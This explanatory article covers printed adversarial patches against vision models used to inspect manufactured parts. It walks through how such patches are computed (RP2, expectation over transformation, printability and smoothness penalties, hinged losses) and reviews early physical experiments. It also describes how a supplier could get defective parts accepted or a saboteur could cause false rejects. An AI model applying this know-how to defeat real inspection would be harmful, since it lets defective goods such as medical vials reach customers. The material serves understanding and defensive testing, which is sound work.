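# Printed adversarial patches on manufactured parts and the reliability of automated visual inspection

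## What a printed adversarial patch is and how automated inspection works

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes a computer vision model to give a wrong result for the object it is attached to. An attacker uses a model to compute the pattern, prints it, and attaches it to an object before the object is photographed. Most research on these patches concerns faces, road signs and household objects, but the same idea applies to the cameras that check manufactured parts for defects.

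A machined steel part arrives under an inspection camera with a scratch deeper than its drawing allows. The camera sends a picture to a model, which should return a high score for "defective", and that score sends the part to the reject bin. The part also carries a small printed label, like those used for batch numbers. If the label's pattern is a working adversarial patch, the score drops below the reject limit and the part goes to the customer. The label does not cover the scratch, which a person looking at the same picture would find at once.

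### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a function from those numbers to a handful of scores, one for each class it can report: say "good", "scratch" and "dent". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants engineers have tuned on example images. A last step called softmax converts the raw scores z into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

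p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The system reports the class with the highest value, in some set-ups only if that value also clears a threshold.

Anyone who has a copy of the model can calculate how much a given score would change if any one input number increased slightly. The list of these rates of change, one for each input number, is called the gradient. Engineers use gradients during training to adjust the model's constants, while an attacker uses them to adjust the image instead.

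Some invented figures show why this is so effective. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by one level moves the score for "scratch" by 0.0001. If the attacker moves every number by one level, each in the direction its slope indicates, the effects add up to about 15, which shifts the odds between two classes by a factor of more than three million. A person would not notice the difference. A patch over 5% of the image holds only about 7,500 of the numbers, so each has to move by about 20 levels for the same total. A change of that size is visible, and an ordinary printer can produce it. The slopes hold only for small changes, so in practice the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

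### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model get it wrong. An adversarial patch is such a change confined to one region. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) distinguish digital attacks, which alter pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which alter the object or scene beforehand.

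Faint digital changes rarely survive printing. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) reported that their digital attack on face recognition changed the pixels of a face by 1.7 on average, whereas printing a pattern and scanning it back introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. This is why printed attacks use strong colours in a small area instead of changes too faint to see.

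A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The two are equivalent when the only classes are "good" and "defective", but they differ when a model sorts defects by type. An untargeted attack can change "scratch" to "dent", and the part is still rejected. Someone who wants to ship scratched parts needs the model to answer "good".

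Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to submit inputs (queries) and observe the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an online service, but on an inspection line each query is a physical part. A supplier who gets rejected parts back does learn some of the results without submitting extra parts. The attacker can also train a substitute model and use it to compute a pattern that may work on the real one.

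All of these attacks happen after training, on models already in use, and NIST classifies them as evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data beforehand, such as by adding pictures of scratched parts labeled "good". Researchers have studied this kind of attack in steel inspection. Unlike poisoning, which builds the fault into the model, a patch leaves the model unchanged and affects only the pictures in which it appears.

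### Inside an inspection station

In automated inspection, a fixture, gripper or conveyor first brings the part to a known position, and a camera then photographs it under a set light and at a set distance (*Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing*, 2023). Engineers work hard to keep these conditions constant. *Inline Quality Monitoring of Reverse Extruded Aluminum Parts with Cathodic Dip-Paint Coating* (2022) describes a line for coated aluminium parts where 19 cameras take around 186 images of a tray of 198 parts within 3 to 4 seconds, while the tray moves at 18 metres a minute. The tray travels only about 3 micrometres during each 10-microsecond exposure, so the images are free of motion blur. The short exposure also keeps out the ambient light of the hall.

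The constant conditions at a fixed inspection station would also help an attacker. The pattern would have to work only under one kind of light and from a few known positions, unlike a pattern for a road sign, which has to work from many distances and in all weather.

Next, software crops the picture to the area that matters. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects plastic strips of five pharmaceutical vials. The software divides each vial into four regions and uses three frames per strip, which makes 60 small images, and the system has 500 milliseconds between acquisitions. Cropping strictly limits where an attacker can place a label, because the model never receives anything outside the cropped area.

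The model then returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Ferrari and colleagues set their threshold using a calibration set of good and defective samples kept separate from the final test, and they reject a product if even one region is bad. Some lines have a third outcome, which is to send uncertain cases to a person. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that does this, sorting a part as good or defective only when the score is high enough. On such a line, a patch that only makes the model unsure doesn't help the attacker, because the part goes to a human inspector, who will see both the scratch and the label.

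Many inspection stations photograph a part from several sides before accepting or rejecting it. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes one that Bosch uses in series production for fuel-injector needles. A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that times the machinery, turns each needle through a full circle in steps of 20 degrees. Two cameras each take a picture at every stop, giving 36 frames per needle. One model outlines small defects on the seat, the region that contains the sealing line, and another classifies images of the shaft as a whole.

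The test set held 380 needles, 104 of them defective. When the station rejected a needle for any detection in any frame, it caught all 104 but also rejected 57.6% of the good needles. The engineers then turned the factory's existing acceptance standards into ten rules about the size, place, type and number of marks on the seat. With the same model outputs, false rejects fell to 10.9% and the station still caught every defective needle.

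Under rules of this kind, an attacker may not need to stop the model from detecting a defect. On most of the lower seat, the Bosch rules allow a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels, or up to 40 by 30 pixels if the model labels it a grinding mark. In principle, a patch could get a scratch of 35 by 29 pixels accepted just by changing its label to "grinding mark", as long as the frame held few other marks.

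The number of frames also matters. *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts* (2026) gives a general rule for a sequence of frames: reject the part if at least K of them each contain at least τ detections. If a scratch triggers detections in v frames, an attacker who wants the part accepted has to suppress the detections in v − K + 1 of those frames. At K = 1, this is every frame in which the scratch shows, and on a rotating part the patch has to be in view in all of them. An attacker who wants a good part rejected needs false detections in only K frames. Multi-view inspection with a low K therefore makes it harder to get bad parts accepted but does almost nothing to stop an attacker from getting good parts rejected.

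### Defect classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most automated inspection uses one of two kinds of model. One is a defect classifier, which learns from labelled pictures of good and defective parts. Rožanec and colleagues worked on several classification tasks from a Philips plant in the Netherlands, including finding double or interrupted printing on shaver logos and dents or stripes on toothbrush shafts. Classifiers are usually the best at detecting known defects, but someone has to collect and label the examples, and a well-run line produces few defective parts.

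An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning mainly from good parts and scoring how much a new part differs from them. The vial system of Ferrari and colleagues trains a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of good vials, so it reconstructs anything unfamiliar badly. The anomaly score is 1 − SSIM(X, X̂), where X is the original picture, X̂ is the reconstruction, and SSIM is a standard measure of the structural similarity between two images.

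PatchCore, the detector that Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, works by comparison. A network trained on ordinary photographs converts each small neighbourhood of a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature. PatchCore stores a representative selection of the features from good parts in a memory bank M. For a new picture it takes each feature t, finds the nearest stored feature m, and keeps the largest of these distances:

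s* = max over t of ( min over m in M of ‖t − m‖ )

A further weighting adjusts s* according to how rare the nearest stored feature is. One unusual neighbourhood is enough for the system to classify the whole image as anomalous.

That design makes it harder to get a scratched part accepted by adding a printed label. If good parts carry no label, the label is an anomaly and may raise the score it is supposed to lower. The pattern would have to make its own features look ordinary and also lower the score at the scratch, where the features depend mostly on the immediate surroundings. A defect classifier is more vulnerable in this respect because nothing in its design makes it treat an unfamiliar label as a defect. It returns scores only for the classes it knows, and the attacker only has to make "good" the highest.

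The attacker's motive determines which error they try to cause. A supplier selling substandard goods wants a false accept, in which a defective part passes as good. A saboteur wants false rejects, in which good parts are thrown out until someone stops the line or turns down the sensitivity. On the vial line, a false accept is more serious because a defective vial can reach a patient, while a false reject wastes a strip of vials. False rejects can also be easier to cause when the system uses an anomaly detector. A saboteur may not need a computed pattern, since a piece of plain tape on the part could be unusual enough to trigger a rejection.

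### Where an attack can enter

Wei and colleagues locate attacks at three places along the path from object to model, starting with the object itself. In manufacturing, many people handle a part before inspection, including outside suppliers, machine operators and whoever applies the labels, and none of them needs access to the inspection computer to tamper with the part. *SHIELD-PCB* (Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, 2024) cites the global outsourcing of circuit-board manufacture as one reason boards need rigorous inspection.

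An attacker can also interfere with the lens, for example by placing a transparent film in front of it. This requires access to the inside of the station, which maintenance staff and the firm that installed it are likely to have. Because the film affects every part that passes, it has to disturb the model without visibly spoiling the pictures. Wei and colleagues describe this trade-off as the basic difficulty of the method.

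The last place an attacker can interfere is the image data, between the camera and the model. Someone who controls the network or the inspection computer can change any pixel exactly, with no loss from printing or lighting. But that person could often change the accept or reject signal directly, so altering the image is a less natural attack on a factory than its prominence in research might suggest. A printed patch arrives on the part, so people who handle the parts can use it without access to the inspection system.

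### The first printed attacks

Printed attacks date from 2016, when Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that they still fooled an image classifier. They also fooled a phone app that ran a different model. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seemed to work only in limited settings, such as right in front of the camera with small changes in light, distance and angle. Also in 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and attached them to real glasses. Three wearers escaped recognition in 80% to 100% of their pictures, though one of them needed larger frames against one of the two face-recognition models tested. The wearers were less reliable at passing for a particular other person, with success rates from 16% to 100%. The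 tests took place in a room without exterior windows and at a fixed distance from the camera, which is closer to the conditions at an inspection station than to those on a street.

Later physical experiments mostly tested attacks in other settings. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on road signs, for instance, and Brown and colleagues made a "toaster" sticker. Wei and colleagues, covering a decade of research on physical attacks, single out face recognition, driving, surveillance, remote sensing and robots as application areas, but not factory inspection. Work on inspection models has mostly stayed digital. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, altered image files of circuit boards without printing any patches. The evidence on how patches survive printing, light and viewpoint therefore comes mainly from other objects, and defect detectors have mainly been shown to fail on edited image files.

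## How a printable patch is computed

An attacker computes a printable patch with the same repeated gradient steps as a digital attack, often starting from a random pattern of coloured cells. The two attacks differ in their objective, the formula whose value these steps lower or raise. Two papers from 2017, one on road signs and one on stickers for any scene, adapted the objective to print, and researchers were still using the same components in 2026.

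### The one-image problem

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, begin with a single picture x and a model f. They look for the smallest change δ that makes the model return a chosen class y*:

minimise H(x + δ, x), subject to f(x + δ) = y*

H measures the distance between two images. Gradient methods handle a strict condition like this poorly, so the usual approach turns it into a penalty:

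minimise over δ: λ‖δ‖_p + J(f(x + δ), y*)

The loss J is large when the model's output is far from y* and close to zero when the model is confident of y*. The term ‖δ‖_p is the size of the change, where p specifies how size is measured. The weight λ sets the trade-off between J and this size. Raising λ makes the change fainter and harder to see, but the change may then fail to make the model output y*.

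The computed change works on the image file but usually fails in print. The size penalty makes it as faint as it can be while still working, so printing errors overwhelm it. The change also spreads over the whole picture, including the background, which a sticker on the object cannot cover.

A patch computed for one picture also fits only one view. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) computed squares of 42 by 42 pixels, each for one position in one picture of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 2% of its area. When a square was moved by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original class with high confidence. The squares were plainly visible, so making a pattern stronger does not by itself make it survive a change of view. On an inspection line, such a pattern would work only if the label and the fixture both repeated their positions to within a pixel.

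### The objective for a given object

Eykholt and colleagues call their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It changes the one-image formula in several places:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E over x_i from X^V of [ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is the mask, a grid the size of the model's input with ones where the sticker goes and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by M removes every change outside the sticker, so the background stays as it was. The mask also sets the sticker's shape. Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on road signs. A rectangular sticker shaped like a batch label would attract as little attention on a machined part.

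The size penalty λ‖M·δ‖_p now applies only inside the mask. The attacker can choose λ to make the change inconspicuous, since it no longer has to be invisible. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce.

The last term is the expected loss, where E is the average over X^V, the range of pictures in which the object might appear. To sample that range, Eykholt and colleagues photographed road signs from various distances and angles and in different light. They then added synthetic variation by randomly cropping the photographs, changing their brightness and distorting them spatially. The pattern δ is the same in every picture, so the loop can lower the average only by finding a pattern that works across many of them.

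The alignment function T_i moves the pattern with the object. If the sign is tilted by 10 degrees in photograph i, T_i tilts the pattern by 10 degrees before adding it to the picture. Without this step, the loop would compute a pattern that stays fixed in the camera's frame while the object turns, whereas a real sticker turns with the object.

Eykholt and colleagues argue for using real photographs because simulated changes can miss physical effects, while *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the expense of collecting them as a major limitation of RP2. At an inspection station the expense would be small, because conditions there hardly vary. Getting access to the station is the harder problem, and an attacker who cannot take photographs inside has to build a copy of the station or rely on simulation.

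### Averaging over many views

Optimising for an average over simulated views is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with this objective:

maximise over x′: E over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness. The distance d is measured in a colour space where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person.

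The program cannot calculate the average over every possible transformation, so it draws a few at random for each step. It applies each one to the pattern, runs the model, and works backwards through the model and the transformation to find the gradient for each cell. It then averages the gradients and updates the pattern once. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses this procedure for patches on traffic signs, but lowers the score of the true class directly instead of working with probabilities.

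A patch with only two cells is enough to show the effect. Let a and b be the brightness of the cells, each between −1 and 1, and suppose the model misses a scratch when its score for "scratch" falls below 0. From two camera positions the scores are:

view 1: 2 − 4a + b

view 2: 2 − a − 3b

| Patch (a, b) | View 1 | View 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best for view 1 alone (1, −1) | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
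| Best for the mean (1, 1) | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

An attacker who optimises for view 1 alone makes *a* as high and *b* as low as possible. The inspection system then misses the scratch in view 1, but in view 2 the scratch's score is twice what it was with the neutral patch. The mean of the two scores is 2 − 2.5*a* − *b*, which is lowest when both cells are at 1. That patch is weaker in view 1 but works in both views.

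A low average does not guarantee success in every view. Suppose the scores are 2 − 4a + 3b and 2 − a − 2b instead. The mean is now lowest at (1, −1), where the scores are −5 and 3, so the patch succeeds in one view and fails in the other. The plain average is therefore a poor objective against a station that rejects a part after a detection in any one frame. The patch (1, 0.6) scores −0.2 in both views. The attacker can find it by counting only the part of each score that lies above 0, so that lowering a score already below 0 gains nothing. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use a loss of this kind, called a hinged loss, for printed patches on vehicle roofs. They apply it to each pixel of the vehicle, so that the loop stops optimizing pixels where the model already fails to detect the vehicle.

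The attacker has to choose the range of transformations. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, brightness shifts of up to 5% of the full range, noise, and changes of position. They made 1,000 adversarial pictures and tested each in simulation under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the model returned the target class in 96.4% of these tests. For 3D-printed objects, they allowed any rotation and multiplied the brightness by between 0.5 and 2.

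Researchers have found that covering a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the picture, and the method does not guarantee that the patch will work outside that range. At an inspection station, a narrow range is enough, so the patch can be smaller or fainter. However, it is then more likely to fail if conditions change in ways the attacker did not plan for, such as a new lamp or a camera mounted at a different angle.

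### Choosing where the patch goes

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the result, so they search for a good position in two passes. In the first, the mask covers the sign's whole surface and the size penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In the second, they place a smaller mask over the regions where the first pass concentrated its changes and recompute the pattern with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

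The two norms lead to different patterns because they weight large changes differently. Suppose a change of one unit lowers the true score by 3 in one cell and by 1 in another, and the attacker needs a total drop of 3. The smallest change under L1 is a change of 1 in the first cell alone, which has a norm of 1, whereas changes of 0.9 and 0.3 in the two cells have a norm of 1.2. Under L2 the split change is smaller, with a norm of about 0.95 against 1. The L1 pass therefore picks out the most sensitive places, while the L2 pass spreads the change over the sticker.

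Later researchers paid more attention to how patches look than to where they are placed, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025). The paper introduces a benchmark that pastes ten existing patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on 50,000 photographs.

On a manufactured part, the attacker has fewer positions to choose from. The label has to lie inside the cropped area, on a surface where a label is plausible, and it must leave the defect uncovered if the attacker wants the part to look untouched. The most sensitive region may well be the scratch itself, in which case the attacker would have to use a less effective position.

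### Keeping the colours printable

A printer can produce only some of the colours that an image file can hold. To find out which, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space and photographed it. They treated the colours in the photograph as printable and reduced them to a set of 30. RP2 uses the score that they based on this set:

NPS = Σ over colours c in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours q of |c − q| )

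For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances from that colour to every printable colour. If the printer can match the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty.

Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1:

| Grey in the pattern | Product of distances | Distance to nearest printable grey |
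|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.1 |

The product of distances gives grey 1.0 almost twice the penalty of grey 0.7, although the printer can match grey 1.0 more closely. The product also shrinks as the set of printable colours grows. With 30 printable colours, each at a distance of 0.66 (the average between two random colours when every channel runs from 0 to 1), it is about 0.000004, which is too small to influence the loop unless it is given a large weight.

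Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, replaced the product with the distance to the nearest printable colour, which removes both problems. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use the square of that distance. But a penalty based only on the nearest colour pulls each cell toward one ink even if another is almost as close. Shrestha and colleagues use a smoothed minimum that responds to the two nearest inks. They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure their own printer's output, instead of assuming a standard set. The effect of using the measured set varied by model.

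Athalye and colleagues include random colour errors among the transformations instead of using a colour penalty. They multiply each of the red, green and blue channels by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. This suits a printer whose colours vary from one print to the next. However, the pattern also has to withstand errors that the printer never makes, and they expected that a more detailed model of the printer would have allowed a smaller change.

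Limiting a patch's colours leaves the attacker with fewer options, even before printing. Karmon and colleagues made patches that work on many images and tested them in the corner of 100 new ones. When they allowed pixel values outside the range an image file can store, the classifier ranked the target class first in 89% of cases. When they kept the values within that range, it did so in 74.1%. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) accordingly treats the non-printability score mainly as a constraint, not as a way to make a patch more effective.

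### Keeping the pattern smooth

Many objectives also include total variation, which measures how much neighbouring cells differ. Thys and colleagues write it as:

TV = Σ over i, j of √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

A penalty on total variation steers the loop toward patterns that remain visible when each camera pixel covers more than one cell. For example, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps and a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has one jump and a total variation of 1. If each camera pixel averages two cells, the first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey. The second becomes 0, 1 and keeps its light and dark halves.

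Shrestha and colleagues calculate how much of a patch's detail the camera can capture. A patch R cells wide and s metres across, photographed at g metres per pixel, has Rg/s cells across each pixel. Their roof patch had 256 cells across 2 metres, so at 5.6 centimetres per pixel each pixel covered a width of about 7 cells. They blur the pattern by a matching amount during optimisation so that the patch's effect does not depend on detail the camera will lose.

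Inspection cameras work much closer, but the software often shrinks the picture before passing it to the model. If a label 10 millimetres wide has 256 cells across, and the software reduces a 50-millimetre-wide crop containing it to 224 pixels across, each pixel is nearly 6 cells wide. That is about the same as in the aerial case, however sharp the camera is.

Researchers set the weights on these penalties by trial and error. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* uses 0.01 for non-printability and 2.5 for total variation, while Liang and colleagues use 0.01 for both. These weights mean little without the penalty formulas. Thys and colleagues sum the colour distances over all the cells, whereas Liang and colleagues average them, which makes the same total 25,600 times smaller for their patch of 160 by 160 cells.

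### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work without any knowledge of the scene around it. Their objective is:

maximise over p: E over x from X, t from T, l from L of [ log Pr(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or resizing, to the patch p and places the result on picture x at position l, replacing the pixels there. The loop adjusts p to maximise the average log-probability of the target class over random pictures, positions and transformations.

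The important difference from RP2 is that Brown and colleagues average over different backgrounds and positions. They change both at every step, so the pattern cannot depend on either. In RP2, every picture shows the same kind of object, such as a stop sign, and the pattern stays in the same place on it, so the pattern can exploit the object's own colours and shapes. *CAAP* (2026), which applies Brown and colleagues' method to palmprint recognition, separates two effects: averaging over inputs makes a patch universal, and averaging over transformations makes it robust to the way the camera captures it.

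Universal patches need more area. Karmon and colleagues put the area Brown's patches need to work reliably, with full knowledge of the model, at about 10% of the picture. Their own squares needed only 2%, but did not have to work in print.

A patch for manufactured parts would fall between the two. The part, the background and the position of the label stay almost the same, but every scratch is different, so the attacker would need to average over many scratched parts of one type. Thys and colleagues did something similar with people, who vary more than road signs. They used photographs of many different people and placed the patch at a fixed position relative to each person. A supplier who makes the parts can easily collect enough defective ones for this, but an outsider may find it hard.

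### Why a small patch can outweigh the rest of the picture

Brown and colleagues suggest that their patch exploits how people set up image classification. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient object. On their account, the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested the salience explanation by trying to undo the effect of a patch. They took a picture of a killer whale that a patch had turned into a "baseball" and used gradients to adjust the whole picture until the model returned "killer whale" again. If the network's answer had depended only on the patch, most of the adjustment should have fallen there. Much of it fell on the whale's body instead, and in some other pictures the patch area hardly changed. This is evidence against the simplest version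 of the explanation, but it is not conclusive, because gradients show the most efficient way to reverse an answer, which may differ from what caused it.

Other findings suggest the mechanism depends on the patch. *IAP* (2025) studied patches too faint for people to notice, using Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of a picture support a model's answer. The strongest point on the map lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases for one network and in more than 70% for all the others. Shrestha and colleagues used the same method and found that their patches weakened the evidence for "vehicle" underneath them without drawing the model's attention. In contrast, *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that patches made to work in any scene generally produce unusually large values in the network's deep layers, which fits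 the idea of salience better.

Many classifiers divide a picture into a coarse grid, score each location for each class and average the scores. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that an attack on the whole picture succeeds by flipping enough locations to dominate this average. A small patch controls only a few locations, so large values there would help. On a grid of 49 locations, if the true class leads the target by 1 point at 46 of them, the target has to lead by more than 15 points at each of the 3 under the patch.

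The salience explanation does not apply well to a model that sorts parts into good and defective. A sticker can resemble a toaster, but "good" is the absence of a defect, so the patch has no object to imitate. If the scratch is not under the patch, the patch also cannot directly weaken the evidence of it. The patch would have to outweigh the scratch in the average of the local scores, which may be easier than outweighing a whole object, since a scratch also occupies only a few locations. This approach fails against a model that uses the highest local score instead of the average, as PatchCore does.

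The choice of loss also affects how well a patch works. Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from a detector that gives each region one score for containing any object and another for the type of object. When they minimised the product of the two scores, one of the patches ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one. Minimising only the score for containing an object worked best. In digital tests, the detector found 26% of the people wearing that patch, compared with 78% for a patch optimised to minimise only the "person" score and 87% for a patch of random noise.

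### What the attacker has to know

All of these calculations use exact gradients, so they need a copy of the model. Eykholt and colleagues make this white-box assumption because an attacker might reverse-engineer a car's model, and because defences should be tested against the strongest opponent. Liang and colleagues still make this assumption in 2026. An attacker without the model can optimise one patch against several substitute models.

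The attacker also has to know how the system prepares its pictures. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their test photographs by hand to match the pictures they had used in the optimisation. Thys and colleagues trained their patch only at the centre of a person, and when it failed, it was usually off-centre. On an inspection line, the attacker would need to know the crop, the resizing, the lighting, the number of frames and the threshold below which a part passes. They would also need a printer whose colours are known and a way to place the label accurately.

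Few people in a factory have all of this. A supplier can put a label on a part but rarely has the model, while the company that installed the station may have the model but has no reason to handle the parts. The manufacturer's engineers have access to both the model and the parts, so they can run the full white-box calculation against their own line and print the resulting patch as a test.

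## The first physical experiments: road signs, a microwave, a mug and a toaster sticker

Two groups tested adversarial patches in the physical world in 2017. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on road signs, a microwave and a coffee mug, and Brown and colleagues put a toaster sticker on a table next to a banana. The field grew from these experiments, and researchers still reproduce them. Both groups attacked small or early networks, so their success rates do not predict how a current inspection model would respond.

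### A lab test and a drive-by test

In 2017, physical attacks had no standard test. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had photographed their prints by hand for *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), without careful control of light, angle or distance. Eykholt and colleagues proposed a two-stage test, first with a still camera in a lab and then from a moving car. Evaluation has lagged behind attack design ever since, and *AdvScene* (2026) still describes it as limited.

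Eykholt and colleagues trained their two road-sign classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN, a network with only three convolutional layers, sorts pictures into 17 types of US sign and got 91% of its test pictures right. GTSRB-CNN sorts German signs and got 95.7% right. The team had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the ones in this network's data with US stop signs. Both networks take pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

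In the lab stage, the camera photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Seven were head-on, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). The other eight were at an angle, all from 20 feet or closer, and the two steepest, 45 and 60 degrees, were both from 5 feet. They then calculated:

success rate = (views where the model reads the clean object correctly and the altered object as the target) / (views where the model reads the clean object correctly)

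Both counts exclude any view in which the model misreads the clean object, so the model's ordinary mistakes are not attributed to the attack. The equivalent at an inspection station is to run each scratched part without the label first and count only the parts that the station rejects. The formula does not include a comparison with a plain sticker of the same size, so it cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. This matters less for a targeted attack, because a plain sticker would rarely make the model read a stop sign as one particular speed limit sign.

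For the drive-by stage, they mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame and applied the same formula. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

### Results on road signs

Some of the altered signs were posters, printed copies that contained the pattern and covered the whole face of a sign. Others were real signs with stickers on part of the surface, made to look like graffiti or black and white abstract art, and only these stickers are patches in the strict sense.

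| Change to the sign | Model and target answer | Lab views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster on a stop sign | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | no test |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN, "speed limit 80" | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
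| Poster on a right-turn sign, changing only the arrow | LISA-CNN, "stop" | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | no test |

LISA-CNN classified every clean sign correctly, so all of its views counted. In the four views where it did not give the altered right-turn sign the attack's target label, it still misclassified the sign as "yield" or "added lane".

The stickers sometimes failed at one distance or angle but worked at a greater one. The graffiti stickers failed only at 5 and 10 feet and worked in all seven views from 15 feet outward. Against GTSRB-CNN, the abstract stickers worked in every head-on view and failed in three of the eight angled ones. At 10 feet, they failed at 15 degrees but worked at 30. Success in two views is therefore weak evidence about a view between them, so an engineer testing a patch on a production line has to do so from the camera's actual position.

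Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly, which the success rates don't show. With the abstract stickers at 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" a score of 0.31. Some inspection lines send parts to a person when the model's score is too low. With a similar cutoff of 0.9, the abstract stickers would have succeeded in none of the 15 lab views against LISA-CNN and in 8 of 15 against GTSRB-CNN. However, an attacker who knew about the cutoff could optimise for a higher score, which Eykholt and colleagues had no reason to do.

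### A microwave and a coffee mug

To test whether the method worked on other objects, Eykholt and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a standard classifier of everyday photographs trained by others. A single sticker on a microwave made the classifier label it "phone" in 9 of 10 views, taken from 2 to 20 feet at 0 and 15 degrees. The sticker failed only in the head-on view at 15 feet. It worked again at 20 feet, but with a score of only 0.31.

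The target for the coffee mug was "cash machine", and the sticker succeeded in 10 of 14 views (71.4%). The table gives the model's top answer and its score:

| Distance | Head-on | At 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inches (20 cm) | cash machine, 0.53 | cash machine, 0.94 |
| 12 inches (30 cm) | cash machine, 0.66 | cash machine, 0.99 |
| 16 inches (41 cm) | cash machine, 0.62 | cash machine, 0.94 |
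| 20 inches (51 cm) | cash machine, 0.84 | cash machine, 0.42 |
| 24 inches (61 cm) | cash machine, 0.70 | pitcher, 0.38 |
| 28 inches (71 cm) | pitcher, 0.59 | cash machine, 0.23 |
| 32 inches (81 cm) | pitcher, 0.50 | pitcher, 0.27 |

The sticker on the mug worked in all eight views from up to 20 inches away, but in only two of the six from farther away. The mug's smaller size in the picture cannot fully explain this drop. The mug is 11.2 centimetres tall, so at 32 inches it still looks about twice as tall as a 76-centimetre stop sign at 40 feet, where the abstract stickers worked. The mug's curved surface may have contributed, but the experiment did not isolate a cause.

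The model never returned "mug" as its top answer, so as an untargeted attack the sticker succeeded in all 14 views. This is less impressive because Inception-v3 chooses among a thousand classes, and several of them, such as "pitcher" and "vase", are close to "mug". A model that can answer only "good" or "defective" has no similar classes that a partly successful attack could push it into.

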